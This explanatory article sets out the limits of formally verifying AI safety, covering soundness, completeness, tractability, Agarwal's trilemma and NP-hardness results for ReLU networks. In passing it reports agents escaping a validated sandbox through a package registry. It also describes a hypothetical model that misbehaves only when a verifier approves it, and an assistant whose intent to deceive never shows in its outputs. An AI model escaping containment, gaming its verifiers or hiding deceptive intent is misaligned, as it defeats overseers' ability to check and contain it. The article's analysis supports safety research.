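# The trade-off between generality, tractability and soundness in verifying AI safety properties

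## What it means to verify that an AI system is safe

In computer science, verification means establishing that a system meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The field developed around ordinary programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) set out a way to prove the correctness of programs in which several processes run side by side, because their steps can interleave in too many orders to test. Lamport later recalled that a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd, on programs that run a single sequence of steps, had inspired the work. Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, raise the same problem in a harder form. A training procedure sets the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, often billions of them, and reading them reveals little about what the network will do on an input that nobody has tried.

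An ideal method for verifying that an AI system will never do a particular harmful thing would be sound, general and tractable. A sound method never wrongly approves a system. A general method covers every input the system can receive and does not reject systems that are in fact safe. A tractable method finishes in reasonable time on systems of realistic size. A method that does well on one of these criteria usually does worse on another.

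### Systems, specifications and safety properties

The simplest way to describe an AI system is as a function f that takes an input x from a set D, called the domain, and returns an output f(x). An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label, while a chatbot takes the text so far and returns a reply. If a chatbot picks its words partly at random, f is still a function if the random draws are counted as part of the input. In a neural network, f is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds further stored numbers, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the results. A common nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

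A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Let φ(x, y) mean that output y is acceptable on input x. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes specifications as conditionals: if the input lies in a set X, then the output must lie in a set Y. In its running example, X contains every image within a small distance ε of a given image, and Y contains every output that scores the right label above all the others. A network meets this specification if it still picks the right label after any change that small. For a chatbot, a specification might require that no reply contain a credit-card number from the training data. "The assistant is harmless" becomes a specification only when someone defines which outputs count as harmful.

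Lamport divided the properties one might prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "the assistant never sends an email without the user's approval". A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "the assistant eventually answers every request".

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the damage. With σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ, and β for a continuation:

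σ violates P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, the run σᵢβ violates P

One of their examples of a safety property is first come, first served, where the bad thing is serving a later request before an earlier one. Once that has happened, nothing the system does afterwards can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite run, because the good thing may happen later.

It can be surprising which properties count as safety properties. "The assistant answers within ten seconds" is one, because once ten seconds pass without an answer, nothing the assistant does later can undo the violation. "In the long run the assistant errs in fewer than one reply in a hundred" is not, because however long the assistant performs badly at first, its error rate could still fall below that limit.

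A single finite run in which the system violates its specification is therefore enough to refute a safety property. The input that leads to the violation is called a counterexample. In July 2026, agents built on an OpenAI research model left an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested and validated that environment, as Kang and Kim recount in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026), but one escape was enough to refute the property "the sandbox is never escaped". A run without a violation does not prove such a property, because the property covers every input and every number of steps.

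### Soundness, completeness and coverage

A verifier is any procedure that takes a system and a specification and approves, rejects or answers "unknown". The term takes in a theorem prover as well as a test suite with a pass mark. Let V(f) stand for the verifier's answer about the system f, and let R be the set of inputs to which that answer applies. Soundness is then the condition

V(f) = approve ⇒ φ(x, f(x)) for every x in R

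A sound verifier never approves a system that violates the specification. A bridge inspector is sound in this sense if every bridge that passes can carry the loads on its certificate. Soundness doesn't limit rejections, so an inspector can reject good bridges and still be sound.

Completeness turns the arrow round:

φ(x, f(x)) for every x in R ⇒ V(f) = approve

A complete verifier passes every safe system. Answering "unknown" about a safe system breaks completeness, just as wrongly rejecting it does. Liu and colleagues describe a common cause of incompleteness, in which a verifier saves time by computing a set of possible outputs that is larger than the true one. If part of that larger set falls outside Y, the set of allowed outputs, the verifier reports a violation, even though the network's real outputs may all lie inside Y.

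Full-domain coverage concerns the set R itself:

R = D

A safety proof can be correct and still give no assurance outside the conditions it covers. In the image example, a proof that small disturbances of one photograph never change its label does not establish the same for any other photograph.

Generality, the second of the three demands, means full-domain coverage together with completeness. Papers define these terms differently. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), which argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, includes full-domain coverage in its definition of completeness. Separating the two is useful because a method can easily have one without the other. For example, it may settle every question about a small region and none about the rest of the domain.

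Papers define "sound" differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use it as above, for a verifier whose approvals are always true, and note that other work uses different terms. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition that requires a verifier's counterexamples to be genuine as well as its proofs.

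For bug-finders, the meaning of "sound" can reverse. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) calls a tool "relatively sound" if its output is always valid, so every bug it reports is real, though it may miss most bugs. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a detector that can find all possible errors of a certain class. Smaragdakis (2016), in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces the split to two communities. Researchers who analyse programs by running them typically use "sound" for a tool that warns only of true bugs, while those who analyse code without running it use it for a tool that catches every bug. When a tool is described as sound, readers therefore need to know whether its alarms or its all-clears can be trusted, because safety depends on the all-clears.

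Even with the definitions fixed, whether a check is unsound or incomplete depends on what counts as a violation. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer gives the example of a bank's fraud check that blocks a traveller's legitimate purchase. For the bank, which wants to stop fraud, the check is incomplete because it rejected something acceptable, while for the customer, who sees the card as a means of payment, it is unsound.

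### Running time and access

A sound and general verifier is of little use if it takes longer than anyone can wait. Let n be the size of the system, counting both its weights and the length of the inputs it accepts, and let T(n) be the longest time the verifier takes on any system of that size. The verifier is tractable if there is a fixed number k such that

T(n) ≤ nᵏ + k for every n

*The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) gives this standard definition of polynomial time for algorithms in general. If the time to inspect a bridge grows with the cube of its length, a bridge twice as long takes eight times as long to inspect, which is inconvenient. If every additional metre doubled the time, inspectors could handle only short footbridges. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

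T(n) is the worst-case running time, so a verifier that finishes within a second on almost every network but takes a century on a few odd ones has a running time of a century. This makes the definition strict, since the odd networks may be ones that nobody would build. The definition also admits some unusable algorithms. Cook points out that a program needing n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even at n = 10, and that some known polynomial-time algorithms have constants too large for practical use. He defends equating "polynomial" with "feasible" only for natural problems. In practice, whether the verifier finishes on systems of realistic size matters at least as much as whether its running time is polynomial.

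What a verifier can achieve in a given time depends on its access to the system. A black-box verifier can only send inputs to the system and record the outputs, while a white-box verifier can also read the weights or the code. The methods that Liu and colleagues survey are white-box, and they give each solver a problem description that includes every weight in the network.

For example, if a network's last step is a ReLU, a white-box verifier can prove that no input in the domain gives a negative output by reading only that step, because a ReLU cannot produce a negative number. A black-box verifier could test a billion inputs, find every output acceptable, and still be unable to rule out a negative output on the next one. Few specifications of interest are this easy to prove, but every method that covers a large domain needs some argument that doesn't check inputs one by one.

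### Three trivial verifiers

Any one of the demands is easy to meet, and so are several together. A verifier that rejects every system is sound because it never approves an unsafe one. For the same reason, no input in the domain can reveal a wrong approval. It also takes almost no time to run. Meyer describes a similar case, a bank that prevents all fraud by declining every transaction. The two-sided definition of soundness, which also forbids false reports of a violation, excludes the verifier that rejects everything but allows one that always answers "unknown". Neither verifier helps an engineer decide which system to deploy.

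The opposite verifier approves every system. It is just as fast, and it is complete because it never rejects a safe system, but it is unsound if any system violates the specification. A more useful version searches for a counterexample for a limited time and approves the system if it finds none. Szász and colleagues observe that every heuristic search of this kind is complete, because it cannot find a counterexample in a system that has none. The search improves on approving everything because it catches some bad systems and proves each rejection with a counterexample. But its approval still doesn't guarantee that a system meets the specification.

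The third verifier tries every input in the domain and approves if all the outputs are acceptable. On a finite domain this is exact: sound, complete and valid for every input. Nor does it need white-box access. Kang and Kim make the corresponding point about whole computers. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could settle its safety by checking each state it can reach, and such a check would amount to a proof. (For idealised programs with unlimited memory, Alan Turing's work on undecidability closes off even this route as a general method.)

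The trouble is the size of the domain. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and consider only prompts of exactly ten tokens, less than a typical sentence. There are 50,000 choices for each position, which gives

50,000¹⁰ = 5¹⁰ × 10⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷ prompts

At a billion tests a second, the verifier would need about 10³⁸ seconds, some 200 billion billion times the age of the universe. A billion such machines in parallel would still need 10²⁹ seconds. Each further token in the prompt multiplies the work by 50,000, and current models accept prompts many thousands of tokens long. If the prompt length stayed at ten tokens and only the network grew, the running time would technically be polynomial, but with a constant factor of 10⁴⁷, the kind of constant that Cook's caveat concerns.

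A verifier that rejects every system is sound, covers the full domain and runs fast, so these three properties are easy to achieve together. The problem becomes hard when the verifier must also be complete, which means approving every safe system, including contrived ones. An engineer may not need completeness, because a verifier would already be useful if it approved a good share of the safe systems that people actually build.

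For program analysers, Meyer proposes a numerical measure in place of the all-or-nothing condition. Precision is c / (c + f), where c is the number of violations the tool correctly rejects and f is the number of false alarms. If two systems in a hundred are unsafe, a verifier that rejects all hundred has a precision of 2 per cent. Meyer considers missed errors worse than false alarms in principle, but he also reports a golden rule among users of such tools that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people stop reading the warnings. A proof that no sound and fast verifier can be complete, such as the one Agarwal offers, does not by itself establish how precise such a verifier could be on the systems that matter.

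## The claim that no verifier can be sound, general and tractable

Researchers who analyse ordinary programs had to choose between soundness, completeness and speed decades before anyone posed the choice for AI. No algorithm can work out everything that an arbitrary program might do, so program analysers have to approximate. Cousot and Cousot (1977) made this approximation systematic in *Abstract interpretation*. In Cousot's (2000) summary, the analyst designs an approximation of the program's possible behaviours and checks the specification against it.

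### How program analysers make the trade

The approximation replaces exact values with simpler descriptions, such as intervals. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 1 and computes y = x − x, which is always 0. An analyser that tracks only intervals subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], because intervals do not record that the two numbers are the same. If the specification requires y ≤ 0.5, the analyser cannot approve this safe program. But it will never approve an unsafe one, because the computed interval always contains the true value.

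In general, let C be the set of everything the program can do, α(C) the tightest description of C in the chosen terms, and A the description that the analyser computes. Cousot (1996), in *Abstract Interpretation*, derives the analyser in such a way that

α(C) ⊆ A

Every analysis is then sound by construction, so nobody has to check the results one by one. Cousot uses "completeness" for the case where the two sides are equal. In the example they differ, since α(C) is [0, 0] and A is [−1, 1]. Even equality would not let a verifier prove every true property, because the description itself loses information. If y can only be 0 or 2, its tightest interval is [0, 2], so an analyser that uses only intervals cannot prove that y is never 1.

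Analysers can also run faster by approximating further. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and goes up by one a million times, an analyser that follows the loop computes [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, and needs about a million rounds before the interval stops growing. A technique called widening replaces the growing upper limit with infinity after a few rounds. The analysis then finishes almost at once, but it may no longer show that the counter stops at a million. Cousot notes that widening can in general prevent exponential running times by making the approximation coarser as the analysis goes on. He also doubted that analysers need to be as fast as compilers, and asked whether it might not be better to spend eight hours of computer time overnight finding a crucial error than eight hours of a programmer's day.

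This method gives up completeness for speed but remains sound. Practical tools often give up some soundness as well. Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs deliberately made unsound choices. One of their examples is eval, a JavaScript command that runs a piece of text as code. A sound analyser has to assume that eval might do anything, while a practical one may assume that it does nothing unless the analyser can determine the text in advance. Livshits and colleagues call a tool "soundy" if it treats most of the language soundly but ignores a few features that experts know to be troublesome. Some of these gaps arise because developers build analysers step by step. Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, describes analysers that at first cannot handle advanced features such as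 exceptions.

Giving up completeness, which means accepting more false alarms, does not always make a sound analysis tractable. According to Livshits and colleagues, modelling every feature soundly usually makes the results too imprecise to use, and the imprecision often makes the analyser slower too, because it has to compute enormous sets of possible values. Widening, by contrast, makes an analysis both coarser and faster.

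Nearly all large JavaScript programs use eval, so an analyser that is sound except for eval may give a full guarantee for very few of them. Java has a comparable feature, reflection, which lets a running program look up and call code by name. An analyser that ignores reflection is likely to miss most of a large program such as the Eclipse development environment. Livshits and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which features their tools ignore and to measure the effect.

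### Agarwal's trilemma in two versions

Ayushi Agarwal, an independent researcher, claims to prove that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable for AI systems. Agarwal posted the argument as a preprint in March 2026 and a substantially different version in May.

In version 1, Agarwal gives three reasons why no verifier can be sound, general and tractable at once. The computational barrier is that exact verification takes too long for large networks and is impossible for some other systems. The internal-structure barrier is that two networks can behave identically even though only one is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend. The finite-evidence barrier is that no finite number of tests can cover an unlimited range of inputs. In version 2, Agarwal replaces generality with completeness and keeps only the computational and finite-evidence barriers.

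Version 2 gives each system a score A\*(θ) between 0 and 1, where θ stands for the system's weights. A system counts as aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, for some tolerance δ. A verifier V then has to meet three conditions:

- Soundness: V(θ) = aligned ⇒ A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ
- Completeness: A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ ⇒ V(θ) = aligned, over the full input domain
- Tractability: V finishes in time polynomial in the size of θ

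If δ is 0, and the score is 1 exactly when every output is acceptable, "aligned" means that the system never produces an unacceptable output. If δ is positive, a system can count as aligned despite some unacceptable outputs. In Agarwal's running example, a simple classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and should output 1. It counts as aligned if it does so on at least 95 per cent of the numbers, so a classifier that fails on 4 per cent passes. This standard suits an error rate but not a safety property, such as a ban on leaking credit-card numbers. For neural networks, the proof of the computational barrier uses the strict form, in which every output must be acceptable.

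The two versions put completeness in different places. Version 1 includes it in the definition of generality, but the surrounding prose also includes it in soundness. If soundness ruled out wrong rejections, a "sound and tractable" verifier would have to settle every question about its chosen region quickly, which nobody knows how to do for neural networks in general. If neither generality nor soundness required completeness, a verifier that rejects everything would be sound, general and tractable, and the trilemma would be false.

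Version 2 solves this problem by defining completeness separately, but it causes new confusion by making full-domain coverage part of completeness. Agarwal applies the scheme to published safety claims. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, and Agarwal marks this claim as not establishing soundness. Google reported top scores for Gemini Ultra on safety benchmarks, and Agarwal marks this claim as not establishing completeness. In both cases, the stated reason is that the developers measured behaviour on a limited set of inputs and the result does not extend beyond it. If coverage were a separate property, both claims would be marked as not establishing coverage.

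According to both versions, a verifier can meet any two of the three requirements. The table lists each pair with the method that version 2 assigns to it.

| Demand given up | Pair in version 1 | Pair in version 2 | Method in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Sound and general | Sound and complete | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, with exponential worst-case running time |
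| Generality (version 1) or completeness (version 2) | Sound and tractable | Sound and tractable | Bound propagation over a limited region, with tools such as α-β-CROWN |
| Soundness | General and tractable | Complete and tractable | A proxy score, such as a threshold on a reward model's rating |

An exact solver searches a region of inputs until it either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists there. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that a network's values cannot exceed for any input in the region. A proxy score replaces alignment with something easier to measure, such as how highly a model trained on people's preferences rates the system's replies.

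In version 1, Agarwal used Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, to illustrate the sound and tractable pair on bounded regions. This conflicts with version 1's own computational barrier, under which verification is NP-complete even on bounded regions, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. Version 2 correctly moves Reluplex to the exact solvers. It also lists α-β-CROWN under two headings because the tool has a fast mode and a complete one. Such a tool's position in the table depends on its settings and on how long the user will wait.

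Bound propagation fits its row less well than it seems to. Under version 2's definition of soundness, approving a system asserts that it is aligned over the full domain, so a tool that has checked only one region would have to withhold approval. If its approval applies only to that region, the tool is sound but lacks coverage. Bound propagation can also check the whole domain at once in polynomial time if the domain is bounded, as with pixel values between 0 and 1. It then usually fails because its bounds are too loose to prove anything, which is incompleteness in the ordinary sense and is what happened in Agarwal's own small experiment.

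The proxy score has a similar problem. Agarwal calls it complete "relative to the proxy objective" because it approves every system that passes the threshold, but any test with a pass mark does that. Under the definition, a complete score would approve every aligned system, but this one might well reject an aligned assistant whose short answers the raters disliked.

The trivial verifiers that reject or approve everything satisfy the definitions, and Agarwal's running example uses the one that always approves. The last two pairs in the table are therefore logically achievable, but the useful methods listed beside them provide something different from what the definitions require.

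### Why the internal-structure barrier fails

Version 1 rests on several conditions, two of which concern the relation between a network's behaviour and its alignment. Writing f_θ for the function that a network with weights θ computes, they are:

- C1: if f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every input x, then θ and θ′ are either both aligned or both misaligned.
- C2: there are networks θ and θ′ with f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every input x, of which one is aligned and the other is not.

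C2 is the negation of C1. No definition of alignment can satisfy both, so a theorem that assumes both applies to nothing.

Part of Agarwal's computational barrier relies on Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, not of how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an example of a property outside the theorem: having at most 100 states, which an algorithm can check by counting. To apply the theorem, Agarwal therefore needs alignment to depend only on behaviour, which is C1. The internal-structure barrier requires the opposite, that systems can differ in alignment even if their behaviour never reveals it.

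Two assistants could give the same reply to every possible prompt even though one of them internally represents an intention to deceive that never affects its replies. They are equally aligned if alignment depends on behaviour, but if it depends on intentions, they may differ, and C2 holds. Rice's theorem then no longer applies, and the barrier blocks only black-box verifiers, because a white-box verifier might find the difference in the weights. A developer could have good reason to look for it, since further training might cause it to affect replies. But safety properties as defined above concern outputs, so two systems with identical outputs either both satisfy such a property or both violate it.

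Agarwal's evidence for the internal-structure barrier also does not establish C2. Most of it shows that different networks can agree on their training data, but not that they agree on every input. Two networks that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere compute different functions, so C1 allows one to be aligned and the other not. The evidence would fit a weaker condition, that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned network and some misaligned network behave identically on all of them. Version 2 adopts an assumption of this form but uses it for the finite-evidence barrier. It drops the internal-structure barrier, and no other part of the argument depends on that barrier.

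### What remains of the argument

Version 2 has two theorems, one for each remaining barrier:

- Computational barrier: sound and complete ⇒ not tractable
- Finite-evidence barrier: sound and tractable ⇒ not complete

These are logically the same statement, that no verifier has all three properties. Agarwal derives the trilemma from the two theorems together, but either would be enough, so if one argument failed, the other could still support the conclusion.

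The proof of the finite-evidence barrier assumes a black-box verifier, so for white-box verifiers the trilemma depends on the computational barrier. For ordinary neural networks, that barrier is an established hardness result, conditional on the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP. Agarwal acknowledges that the individual ingredients are well known and cites abstract interpretation as an earlier case of giving up completeness for tractability. The contributions Agarwal claims are the combination of the two barriers, a proof that they are independent, and a measure of how much a verifier must give up.

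The claim that any two of the demands can be met together also needs a restriction. Agarwal's framework covers Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation that a program can. No verifier for these systems is both sound and complete, however long it runs. A verifier that was both could decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. Gumbau Mezquita draws this conclusion explicitly, and it also follows from Agarwal's own theorem that the problem is undecidable whatever resources the verifier has. The sound and complete row of the table is therefore empty for Turing-complete systems. In the running example, Agarwal illustrates that row with a verifier that queries every rational number between 0 and 1, but there are infinitely many, so the verifier never reaches a verdict.

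For a finite system, by contrast, a verifier can be both sound and complete if given enough time. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, are not strictly Turing-complete, so for them the obstacle is running time. The part of the trilemma that applies to white-box verification of such systems is that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time verifier is both sound and complete, over the full domain, for every ReLU network and every specification of a standard linear kind. The result may not apply to a verifier built for a restricted class of networks.

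### Responses and similar claims

Two later preprints discuss Agarwal's trilemma, and neither disputes it. Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma of the same form from different theorems and says that this version "sharpens" Agarwal's by making it structural rather than statistical. That contrast applies to Agarwal's finite-evidence barrier but not to the computational barrier, which involves no statistics.

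Gumbau Mezquita separates two cases. For one system in one fixed, finite environment, an algorithm can decide safety by exhaustive search, but in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The hardness result assumes that alignment specifications need an especially expressive logic. Some may, but a simple ban on a particular output does not. For all possible finite hardware configurations taken together, the problem is undecidable. A developer who runs a fixed model on known machines does not need to solve this second problem. Gumbau Mezquita includes it because a system that can rewrite itself might end up in a configuration nobody has checked, and also argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite.

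Other papers use the word "trilemma" for different claims. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a choice between three policies: limiting what AI systems can do, accepting a risk that nobody can eliminate, or finding approaches that do not rely on checking behaviour against a specification. Sahoo and colleagues' 2025 trilemma concerns whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, can represent diverse values and withstand attacks while remaining tractable.

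*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), the other preprint to take up Agarwal's results, uses them to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann adds that the results describe the worst case, so they count against a general procedure for certifying alignment but do not imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify.

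## Why exact verification takes too long

A sound and complete verifier has to give the right answer for every system in its class, including the hardest ones. Verifying some ReLU networks amounts to solving a Boolean satisfiability problem, and every known method for solving such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. No verifier gives the right answer for every program that can run without limit, however long the verifier runs.

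### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

To verify a network exactly, one has to settle whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, call this the reachability problem. The verifier receives a network N, a set X of allowed inputs and a set B of forbidden outputs, with linear inequalities describing both sets. It has to decide whether

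N(x) is in B for some x in X

Any such x is a counterexample. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues argued in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method.

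The hardness proof starts from the satisfiability problem. A formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals, which are variables or their negations. A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. This is a standard NP-complete problem when each clause has three literals.

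To translate a formula into a network, give each variable an input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that its negation has the value 1 − x. For each clause, let s be the sum of the values of its literals. The network then computes

min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

This clause value is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. But the network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. To detect them, it computes a further value for each variable:

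x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This fraction check rises from 0 to ½ as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. It is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

In the forbidden output, every clause value is 1 and every fraction check is 0. A satisfying assignment produces this output. Conversely, any input that produces it must consist of zeros and ones, because every fraction check is 0, and must make at least one literal true in every clause. The network therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

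For example, the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" requires exactly one of the two variables to be true. The sum is a + b for the first clause and 2 − a − b for the second.

| Input (a, b) | "a or b" | "not a or not b" | Fraction checks | Forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | No |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | No |

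The input (1, 0) is a counterexample, corresponding to the satisfying assignment in which a is true and b is false. Adding the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b" makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments violates one of the four clauses, so the new network is safe. Yet at (½, ½) all four clause values are 1, so only the fraction checks keep the network from producing the forbidden output.

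A puzzle with two variables has only four assignments to try, but one with n variables has 2ⁿ. The network that encodes the puzzle needs only one ReLU per variable and one per clause, so the translation is quick. A polynomial-time verifier that was sound and complete for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every satisfiability problem in polynomial time.

The 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues used a different fraction check, with a small tolerance ε. Sälzer and Lange showed that this check was flawed because it accepted every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with a sign-reversed version of the check above, built from two ReLUs. Katz and colleagues fixed the flaw slightly differently in a 2021 extended version of their paper.

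### What makes a network hard to verify

Showing that the problem is in NP also requires a short proof for every "yes". Katz and colleagues gave no argument that a counterexample, whose coordinates are real numbers, can always be written with few enough digits to serve as this proof. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on, passing their input through, and which are off, returning zero. Once this list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a computer can check in polynomial time whether a linear function reaches B from X.

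The same idea gives an exact but slow verifier that tries every pattern. The two-clause network in the example has four ReLUs and so 16 patterns. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, this verifier runs in polynomial time, even if the network has many inputs.

Other restrictions help less than one might expect. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables, they use the output

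y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

where i runs over the variables, j runs over the clauses, and every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second is zero only if every clause holds. So y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and proving that the output of this one-layer network always stays below n/2 amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

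The problem also stays hard if the weights are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. The expanded version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks whose hidden units are all ReLUs, and shows that the problem is still in NP with any piecewise linear activation function.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that no practically relevant class of networks is likely to have a polynomial-time verifier. Their proofs support this for classes defined by depth, number of outputs or choice of weights. The proofs don't cover classes defined in other ways, such as networks trained to be easy to verify.

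Every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, but no known method of proof gives a short proof of safety for every safe network. Most complexity theorists expect that none exists. If they are right, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, and even a verifier that immediately found the shortest proof would take too long to write it down.

### Programs that can run without limit

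A network with fixed layers does a fixed amount of work on each input, whereas a program with loops may never stop. Deciding whether an arbitrary program stops is the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, give a short version of the argument. Let A be a verifier that always finishes and never wrongly approves a program as halting. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code, then loops forever if A approves and halts otherwise. If A approved G, G would loop forever and the approval would be wrong. Because A is sound, it cannot approve G, so G halts. A therefore fails to approve a program that halts, so A is not complete.

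*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to AI systems. The adversarial model in the paper runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves only if the verifier approves the code.

Kang and Kim derive the result for safety properties from Turing's theorem. Take any program Q that violates the specification. For each machine e, build a program Pₑ that first simulates e and, if the simulation ever ends, goes on to run Q. Then

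Pₑ is unsafe ⇔ e halts

An algorithm that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem. The argument assumes that the simulation neither violates the specification itself nor prevents Q from violating it afterwards. The textbook proof of Rice's theorem uses the same construction, except that the constructed program behaves like a program that has the property instead of running Q. Kang and Kim give a direct proof because Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, whereas an escape from a sandbox is an event during the run.

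### Why better guessing does not settle the question

Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x, has violated the specification within s steps. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. Safety and its opposite then have different logical forms:

P is unsafe ⇔ Viol(P, x, s) for some x and s

P is safe ⇔ Viol(P, x, s) for no x and s

A single pair (x, s) is a finite witness that P is unsafe. Many safe programs also have a finite witness of their safety, namely a proof that a computer can check, but no system of certificates covers every safe program without also covering some unsafe ones. If one did, safety would be decidable, because a verifier could alternate between searching for a violation and searching for a certificate, and it would always find one or the other. In logic, a claim that a single finite witness can establish is called Σ₁, and its negation is called Π₁,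 which explains the title of Kang and Kim's paper.

AI systems are increasingly good at proposing candidates, such as inputs that might break a program or steps that might complete a proof. Kang and Kim show that this ability does not make safety decidable. They consider a loop that takes candidates from any computable source, checks each one by running it, and stops after a number of attempts set by any computable rule. Any violation the loop reports is real, but for infinitely many unsafe programs it stops without finding one and wrongly reports that there is none.

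The loop must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list the correct answers for those programs in a table. The loop and the table together would then decide safety for every program, which is impossible. The proof requires only that a computer can run whatever produces the candidates, so it also holds for a model trained on every exploit ever written.

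A better source finds more violations within the same budget, which helps testers. But a failed search proves safety only if someone knows in advance how far the search has to go, and no algorithm can compute that limit for every program. The same result applies to a model that searches for safety proofs. Any proof that passes the check is valid, however the model found it, but the search may never end, even if the program is safe.

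### Transformers, precision and context length

Most language models are transformers, networks that relate each token to the others through a mechanism called attention. How hard they are to verify depends on whether we assume that their arithmetic has unlimited precision and whether we allow their inputs to be arbitrarily long.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read an input and accept or reject it. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether such an encoder accepts any input. A verifier faces this problem if "accept" stands for a violation. They find that no algorithm can solve it for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. The problem becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, as on real hardware, but they find that it is still NEXPTIME-hard in some settings and can be solved within NEXPTIME in others.

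NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. If a verification problem is NEXPTIME-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P equals NP. For ReLU networks, the same conclusion depends on the conjecture that P does not equal NP.

Deployed models also limit input length. Suppose that a model uses finite precision, accepts at most L tokens and returns a reply of limited length, and that L counts towards the size of the system. A harmful prompt is then a short proof that a violation exists, because anyone can run the model on it and check the reply. The search for such a prompt is therefore in NP, a much smaller class than NEXPTIME, but that doesn't make it easy. The logic puzzles still fit inside ReLU networks that read a fixed number of tokens, and they no longer need fraction checks, because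 two tokens can represent true and false directly.

### Worst cases and whole classes

Großmann's caution about worst-case results applies to all of these. They limit what a single procedure can do for a whole class of systems, but they do not show that a particular system cannot be proved safe. For any one program, either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, so the question is technically decidable, though this does not show which algorithm is right. Kang and Kim compare the situation to mathematics, where no algorithm can decide which statements are theorems, yet mathematicians prove theorems all the time. Engineers have likewise proved safety properties of programs they wrote with a proof in mind.

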